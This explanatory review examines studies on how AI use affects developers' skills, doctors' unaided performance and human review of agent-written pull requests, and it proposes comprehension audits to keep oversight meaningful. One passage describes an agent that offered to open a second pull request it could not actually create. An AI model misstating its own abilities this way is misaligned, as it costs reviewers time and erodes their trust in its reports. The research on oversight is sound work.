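For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, calls them mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

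The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, a gap of 17 percentage points. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 100. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison. They think the developers without AI learned to debug by getting stuck. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Someone who counted only those errors would have correctly concluded that the assistant produced working code, but would have missed that its users were becoming less able to tell when code doesn't work.

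The result depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six styles of use.

| Style | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
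| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. These people chose their own style, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, so the result doesn't show that developers should ask more questions. An average of two people is also weak evidence.

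The trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. It also used a chat assistant, not an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the second limitation. In that study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced better code in less time but scored much lower on questions about that code. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, its users did only slightly better, and that advantage reversed after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less.

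These students might struggle to review the agent's next change to the game, since they didn't fully understand the existing code. In both groups, students who started with better web-development skills understood their code better.

Evidence from everyday work is more mixed. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who said that with AI they spend less time stepping through code with a debugger and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI. If they now find bugs by asking the AI, they may be getting less debugging practice than that rate suggests. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who asked the AI to find bugs had the lowest scores.

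### Doctors before and after AI

The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in roughly the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

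The detection rate fell at all four centres, probably not by chance alone, but a change in the patients may help explain it. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. That reason can greatly affect how often doctors find growths. In a later Norwegian study, they found larger growths in about 56% of patients having follow-up checks but only 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

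Another of the Polish figures suggests that the mix of patients changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. AI normally raises the rate, by about 8 percentage points in a set of randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, though.

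Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, they may have inspected less thoroughly, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

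The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill, although it shares an author with the Polish study. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

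| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian study could also have missed a moderate loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also wouldn't show whether they had started to overlook smaller growths.

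Other research gives little evidence of lasting deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years, though doctors may improve over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one. So it is plausible that routine AI use makes experts less thorough when they work without it, but there is no good evidence yet that they lose the skill.

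### Testing which cause is at work

Suppose a team's reviewers used to catch 70% of planted bugs but now catch 50% of those planted in a new agent's code. To find out why, a manager could have the reviewers work without AI tools on a new set of bugs that are as hard to find as the old ones. If they still catch 70%, the errors in the new agent's code are harder to see. If they catch 50%, the reviewers have become worse at catching bugs.

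The manager could also give the reviewers the right answer when they check the new agent's code, such as a list of the outputs the program should produce. This should help a lot if they miss errors only because the errors are well hidden. It should help less if they lack skill, because they still have to work out whether the code would produce those outputs. The test only works if using the answer takes some skill, so it would fail with a two-choice reading question, where anyone who has the right answer will catch every error.

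| Cause | Old kinds of bug, without AI | New agent's code, with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are harder to see | Catch as many as before | Catch many more |
| Reviewers have less skill | Catch fewer than before | Catch somewhat more |

The Polish study was a test of the first kind, but nobody knew how many adenomas the patients had. A second examination of the same patients would have shown what the first doctor missed.

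Reviewers who do worse without AI may be making less effort rather than losing skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, in a reading experiment with 168 people, those who had used AI solved 76% of the problems after the researchers took it away, compared with 89% for those who never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems. They can't have forgotten how to read after a few questions, so they had probably become less willing to make an effort. Testing reviewers again after a few weeks without AI would help tell which has happened, since effort should return sooner than a lost skill.

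It may be hard to keep people away from AI for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

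## Four hundred reviewers of pull requests written by AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far tested people for no more than a few hours. Open-source projects offer a longer record, because GitHub publicly shows who reviewed each pull request, when, and what they wrote.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this record to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. As these reviewers gained experience, they approved more often, requested changes less often and left fewer comments. The researchers attribute this mainly to *habituation*, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes start to approve by reflex. But an improvement in the agents' code could also explain nearly everything in the data.

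### What the reviewers did

The data come from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It includes reviews and comments for 33,596 of them. These pull requests come from 2,807 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity.

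Yu and colleagues selected everyone who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
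| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (by subtraction) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. If we compare the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews instead, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

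The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time on them. The longer wait in a queue is plausible, but they had no data on how long reviewers spent reading.

### What the approval rate counts

The approval rate here is the share of reviews that are approvals, not the share of pull requests approved. If a reviewer gives every pull request two reviews with comments and then a third approving it, the approval rate is 33%. If the agent improves and needs only one review with comments before approval, the rate rises to 50%, although the reviewer still approves every pull request.

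A drop in comment-only reviews can't be the whole explanation. That alone would have made requests for changes a larger share of all reviews, but their share halved. Among reviews that gave a verdict, approvals rose from 71% to 88%. So reviewers objected less often, but perhaps because they found less to object to.

The rise in approvals could account for nearly all of the 22% drop in inline comments, because people usually have little to say when they approve something. If approvals contained no inline comments at all, the other reviews would have averaged 1.40 comments in the first tenth and 1.37 in the last. Yu and colleagues found that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and they take this as a sign of less effort. The extra approvals could explain that pattern too, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of less effort than it seems.

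Yu and colleagues also argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more pull requests but inspect them as closely as before. But a sensible reviewer checks less when errors become rarer, as in Lijo's model.

### Attempts to rule out better code

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that updates to the agents during 2025 may have improved the code, and that they had no measure of its quality. They looked for indirect evidence instead.

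Approvals should depend on the date if the agents had improved, and on how many reviews a person had done if practice had changed the reviewers. Yu and colleagues fitted a model with both factors for each of 343 reviewers. On average, the number of past reviews predicted approval and the date added little.

For any one person, the number of reviews done and the time passed rise together. Someone who reviews one pull request every Monday has done ten reviews after ten weeks, and no statistical method can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Real people review less regularly, which makes some separation possible, but 17 reviews are very few for this purpose. It would be better to compare different people in the same month, for example by checking whether people who had been reviewing agents since January approved more in June than those who had started in May.

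Even if reviewers do approve more code as they gain experience, the cause might not be laxer checking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) suggests that developers get better at writing prompts as they gain experience with agents. Many people who review an agent's code also requested it. A reviewer who has learned to give clearer instructions will get better code from the same agent, and will be right to approve more of it.

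Yu and colleagues also checked whether pull requests had become easier to review, and found that the median size stayed flat. But size is a weak guide to difficulty. Two hundred lines of spelling corrections are easier to approve than one changed line in the code that checks passwords. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects usually merged more than 80% of agents' typo fixes, but at times fewer than 60% of their changes to how a program uses language models. Approvals could therefore rise without pull requests getting smaller, either because agents did easier tasks or because they wrote the same amount of code with fewer faults.

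Another check used reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by about 9 or 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues read this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, not one particular agent. But all these agents could have improved at the same time. The similarity also disappears in the larger group of repeat reviewers:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate | 95% confidence interval |
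|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's increase is clearly more than chance. The other estimates are too imprecise to show whether the agents differ, and Yu and colleagues call this check underpowered.

The most informative comparison was with pull requests that people wrote in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and people's code in 37.8%. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain why approvals rose for agents. But the comparison doesn't show whether agents improved while human programmers didn't, or reviewers became habituated to AI code in particular, because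 either would raise approvals only for agents.

The human data also have problems. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), AIDev's human pull requests run only to June 2025. If so, the reviews from July, when approvals dropped to 22.2%, concern pull requests that were still open after weeks, which are probably the troublesome ones. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of what appear to be the same 6,618 human pull requests because bots or AI agents had written them. Yu and colleagues don't mention removing any.

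### The language of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up published in September, reports the same rise in approvals. It uses the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews, so it is not independent evidence that the rise happens elsewhere. It describes the approval rate for human code as having no clear direction, whereas the June paper described a decline.

The follow-up adds an analysis of what reviewers wrote. If people had stopped reading the code properly, their comments might have become vaguer. The researchers measured 10,104 inline comments by how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments named specific files, lines or pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or called for a change. None of the four measures fell reliably with experience. Average comment length stayed about the same, at 17.6 words in the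 first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

This is mild evidence against habituation, because reviewers' comments were about as specific as before. But a careless reviewer might approve without commenting, which would leave no language to analyse.

The researchers also had a language model turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would if the order were random. The follow-up treats this as a sign that reviewers were adapting to the agents, but a change of subject would have the same effect. Someone who reviews a login page in March and a database in June will write different comments without being less careful. The changes also went in different directions for different people, which doesn't look like a general decline in care.

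### Why other studies find more or less review

Yu and colleagues could study only pull requests that somebody reviewed. Duma and colleagues looked at all 33,596 pull requests in the detailed part of AIDev and found no recorded review for 61%. Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened.

How much review the agents' code received depends on the definition. All of these figures describe the same pull requests:

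| What is missing | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Any review, as Duma's team counted it | 61.4% |
| Any review or comment from an account other than the author's | 60.3% |
| A formal review | 75.8% |
| Any human participation, as Duma's team counted it | 84.1% |

Duma and colleagues probably counted only part of the review activity. They report 39,122 review comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev stores 28,875 formal reviews and 19,450 inline comments separately, so their count would miss a reviewer who approved a change without joining the discussion. The researchers warn that their method misses silent approvals and that maintainers may read code without leaving any trace.

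A small change in the filters can also reverse the impression of how many pull requests people review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev, removed 1,249 that it described as having no human comments, and called the other 9,799 "human-reviewed". Duma and colleagues counted only 5,350 pull requests with any human participation in the entire detailed set. One possible explanation is that the filter removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed but kept those with no reviews at all.

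The choice of repositories matters just as much. In repositories that also had human pull requests in the sample, Duma and colleagues found that 71% of the agents' pull requests had some review, compared with 65% of people's. People took part in reviewing about the same share of each, 30% of the agents' and 31% of people's. In the remaining repositories, only about 26% of the agents' pull requests had any review. The overall figure of 61% without review therefore reflects projects where agents work largely unsupervised more than it reflects how reviewers treat AI code in projects that receive both kinds. Reviewers could likewise seem to become more lenient if they moved to a project with looser standards.

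Even the direction of the trend is disputed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected pull requests from 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. Among merged pull requests by agents, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human code. They present this as the opposite of habituation, but habituation is still possible, because people may look at more pull requests and examine each one less closely. Yu and colleagues' data also end in July 2025, before most of the increase in human review.

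Agarwal and colleagues show that the rate of independent review depends heavily on how the developer who started the agent is classified. In the average project, that developer alone examined 40.1% of the agent's merged pull requests. If the developer counts as the author, someone independent examined about 25% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, the developer's reviews are independent too, and the figure for agents rises to about 66%.

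Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that any increase in leniency had little effect on what projects accepted. They studied 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025, and divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. The estimated probability that a pull request would be merged was 65.4% in the first period and 67.7% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If reviewers had become much less critical of similar code, we would expect a larger increase.

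In the last period, merge rates for Copilot and Devin were higher than in the first, while those for Codex and Cursor were the lowest of any period. Approval also rose most for Copilot and Devin in Yu and colleagues' larger group. Some agents improving more than others would explain this better than reviewers becoming careless about AI code in general, though neither study can rule out chance.

Another sample seems to show that people are more thorough with AI code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed inline conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a person started about an agent's code had 11.8% more comments than those about human code, or about 1.97 instead of 1.76.

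But this count includes the agent's own replies. Agents often answer a comment in writing, while a human author can simply fix the code. In one conversation of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to split its work into two pull requests. The agent offered to create the second one, but when the reviewer later asked where it was, it turned out that the agent couldn't create pull requests. Extra rounds like these take up a reviewer's time without finding more faults. The average also leaves out every change that reviewers approved without starting a conversation, so it could rise even if most code got less attention.

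Counts of human comments have a similar problem, because some comments are instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check. A developer can write many such instructions without evaluating the code. In the repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that these instructions made up 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

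Reviewers say they are more careful with AI code than with human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. These answers don't contradict the rise in approvals, because someone can trust AI code less than human code and still check it less than they did a year ago. The survey also relies on self-reports.

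### How to settle the question

Researchers could find out whether the later code was better by asking new reviewers to check both early and late code. They would pick pull requests at random from the early and late reviews by the same 400 people, matching them by project, agent and type of task. For each one, they would restore the version the original reviewer saw, before anyone fixed it. Two experienced developers from outside the project would then look for faults serious enough to block a merge.

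The fresh reviewers must not know when the agent wrote the code, since they may expect newer agents to do better. They also shouldn't see the original comments or decision. It would be safest to hide that an AI wrote the code, although the evidence on such labels is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, which found no clear effect of labelling code as human or AI. They also describe an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which people accepted code slightly less often when it was labelled as machine-written.

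The researchers would then check how many of the faults the original reviewer had flagged. Suppose the original reviewers flagged half as many faults in the late pull requests as in the early ones. The code would have improved if the fresh reviewers also found half as many, but if they found the same number in both, the original reviewers would have started to miss more.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. With about 300 pull requests from each period, it would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of faulty ones from 30% to 20%. If each of the two fresh reviewers spent half an hour on each pull request, the reviews would take about 600 hours in total.

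Outsiders would miss some faults that only someone who knows the project could see. This would have little effect on the comparison if they missed the same share in both periods. But if newer agents make mistakes that are harder to spot, outsiders would miss a larger share of the faults in the later changes, and the code would seem to have improved more than it had. Researchers could also run the early and late changes against tests that the projects have added since, which can reveal faults that every reviewer overlooked.

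## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

It is hard to tell from Yu and colleagues' data whether reviewers objected less because they checked less. At one software company, human checking clearly fell, so researchers could examine whether this did any damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

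In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Developers reached it in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review. The last column shows how many there would be by April 2026 for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. (It is a rough calculation, because the shares and the growth figure may not start in exactly the same month.)

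| | Share at first | Share by April 2026 | Number per 100 earlier pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 → 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 → 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 → 99 |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 → 260 |

The number of reviews with written comments rose roughly in line with the number of reviewers, even though their share of all reviews fell. Looking only at the share could lead someone to conclude that the code had become nearly twice as good. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much careful checking as before, but on much more code. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

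Company policy also explains some of the drop. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which let it keep up without adding them to the queue for human review. Among pull requests that still got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before volume grew.

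### Why the number of reverts may not show the harm

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, meaning they undid an earlier pull request, fell slightly. If human review had been catching many serious faults, that share should have risen once there was less human review.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. According to estimates by He and colleagues, heavy AI use multiplied the number of pull requests per developer by 1.8 and the number of reverts by 1.4. A team that used to have 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 among 1,800. The share drops from 2% to 1.6%, but the team has to undo 40% more changes. The share is the right measure of how reliable each change is, but the number of reverts matters more to customers affected by the failures.

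A revert also depends on people, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault, and developers notice 20 and undo 10. If 80 of the next 1,000 contain one, but developers notice only 32 and undo 10, the revert rate stays at 1%.

Developers may well have become more willing to fix bugs, since AI makes fixes easier to write. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, much faster than reverts. But developers may also have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, and the company's data don't show which bugs the fixes were for. Some of the growth may also not be real, because the researchers identified fixes mainly by the pull requests' titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

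He and colleagues therefore also looked at what authors did in the week after each merge. After an AI-labelled pull request, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors were probably just busier. The test misses fixes by other developers and doesn't show whether a fix was related to the earlier change. It is also noisy, since authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all pull requests.

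Neither test compares code that a person reviewed with code that no one reviewed, though that comparison would be more informative. So the code may have been good enough not to need the missing human reviews, AI reviewers may have replaced them, or the harm may not have shown up in these measures. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, and say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

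### More comments on AI-labelled code

Some evidence suggests that reviewers weren't simply neglecting AI code. After the company set its target, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, and were no less likely to get a human review.

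This comparison is between pull requests from the same month, so it can't rule out a general decline in checking. If reviewers became half as careful with everything, AI-labelled code could still get 9% more comments. The AI-labelled changes may also have been more complex in ways that line counts don't capture.

Some of the comments may not be reviews. The researchers removed comments by bots, but they don't say that they removed comments by the pull request's author. In open-source projects, Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool. If the company's developers did the same, the extra 9% could be authors' instructions to an agent about what to fix.

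### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced each of 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half later. AI reviewers then examined the same pull requests without being told that there was a bug.

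The five highest-ranked comments from Claude Opus 5, the best model in July 2026, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, identified 47.7%. Opus 4.6 found 59% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed. A company that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 4.6 would therefore miss many of the bugs its reviewers catch but find others that they miss.

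Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone catch 50%. The human score is 50% only because they built the test from equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. With 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, it would be 80%. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder for AI reviewers too.

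Most companies' code is private, and AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 similar tasks from two private repositories than on the open-source tasks. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required running a test or knowing something about the wider project.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 174 known defects from open-source Python projects. The best systems found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist, which they also tested, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. A reviewer can make sensible comments and still miss bugs, so developers who like an AI reviewer's comments can't conclude that it has checked the code well.

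AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested how well six of them judged whether programs were correct. They wrongly accepted only about 1%, but wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs, and 16% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Developers who get too many false alarms may learn to ignore valid warnings.

Developers don't seem to think AI review is thorough. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

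Still, AI review may not have to be very good to make up for the drop in human review. The share of pull requests with written comments from people fell from 39% to 21%. If a human review with a written comment catches half of the bugs in a pull request and a silent approval catches none, the share of bugs that people caught would have fallen from about 20% to about 10%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, so they would need to get only about 15% of the bugs in those pull requests fixed to offset this. (This assumes that they were just as good at the start, when they covered 19%, and that they found bugs independently of people.) If they found a third of the bugs and developers fixed half of those, about 17% would get fixed, slightly more than needed.

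In that case, the average pull request would be about as reliable as before, but three times as many bugs would have got through because the volume tripled. If silent approvals also caught some bugs, AI review would have had less to make up for, because the share of pull requests approved silently hardly changed.

### Whether anyone acts on AI comments

An AI reviewer's comment makes no difference if the author ignores it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, looked at 518,000 merged pull requests on which AI reviewers had commented. In more than half, no person commented or changed the code afterwards. The authors may have read the comments and found nothing worth doing. Experts who checked a sample of 150 comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues, so ignoring a comment was often reasonable. (Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI reviewers.)

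Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by AI reviewers ended after the first comment. AI suggestions may be less likely to be right, but they are also easier to ignore, since ignoring a colleague might cause offense.

Projects seem less likely to accept agents' code when only bots have commented on it. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of such pull requests, compared with 68.4% of those where only people had commented. This doesn't show that the bots reviewed badly, because maintainers may not have bothered to comment on pull requests they never wanted.

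Resolution rates make AI review look more effective. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in popular Python projects, and their figures imply that developers resolved about 71%. But on GitHub, "resolved" only means that someone clicked a button to close the conversation. People click it after fixing a fault, but they can also click it because they disagree with the comment or want to tidy the page. The rate can also miss fixes, since Cynthia and colleagues found developers who had fixed the problem without closing the conversation. Among the unresolved comments that they examined, common reasons were that the AI reviewer was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose.

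A review comment can also seem settled because the code has changed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. Someone reformats the line, so the comment no longer matches the code, but the bug is still there. A later change makes the function reject negative numbers but not zero, so it would pass a test of the reviewer's example, −3. Another developer then fixes the bug completely, but a change elsewhere in the program brings part of it back.

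Alenezi used artificial code histories to test a simple rule that treated a problem as resolved once the commented line had changed. The rule marked 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem as resolved. The histories deliberately included partial repairs and relapses, so the error rate in real projects is probably different. But a company that wants to know whether AI review works should test for the problem again instead of counting closed conversations.

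### Comments per line at 224 organizations

The company may be unusual, since it set an ambitious target and didn't limit spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for a similar decline in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations by comparing early 2024 with the nine months up to June 2026.

Reviewers kept looking at pull requests. Throughout the study period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

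By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests without detected AI use and 36% for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were less attentive.

Their monthly totals make it possible to work out the average pull request behind these rates:

| Merged pull requests with human review | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
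|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Changed lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. Most of the drop in the published rate came from longer pull requests. AI-assisted pull requests got as many comments each as the others, and their rate was lower only because they were longer.

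Comments per pull request isn't necessarily a better measure than comments per line. If a change is twice as long and the code is no better, a careful reviewer should find about twice as much to say. But the researchers counted every changed line, including those in automatically generated files, which reviewers can often skip. Comments per fault would be the ideal measure, but nobody counted the faults.

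The rate also fell sharply for code without detected AI use. Some of that code was probably AI-written, because the researchers could detect AI only when a tool had left a trace, such as a note in the commit. Reviewers with more code to check may also have had less time for everyone's work, and AI reviewers may have made some of the comments that people would have made. These explanations could all hold even if people hadn't grown used to AI code in particular and come to trust it. The rates also fell, to 52% and 36%, in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so a change in the mix of projects isn't the main cause.

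Human review did become much less common for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, probably with a lot of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The rate was still about 44% in projects that were active throughout, which means that much of the decline comes from other projects joining the data.

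### Testing whether people understand the code

Comment counts are a very indirect measure, so Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which developers explain their work. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where AI increasingly helps to build the next AI systems.

An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice, where they must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display information but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important part. If the team fails, it must pause the work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work.

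In a fictional example, a team builds a program that ranks experiments. Colleagues review every pull request, and all automatic tests pass. The team leader says the program leaves out experiments that stopped early. When an auditor asks to see where in the code this happens, they discover that the program fills in the missing scores with the median, so an unfinished experiment could win. Counting review comments or approvals would not have revealed the leader's mistake.

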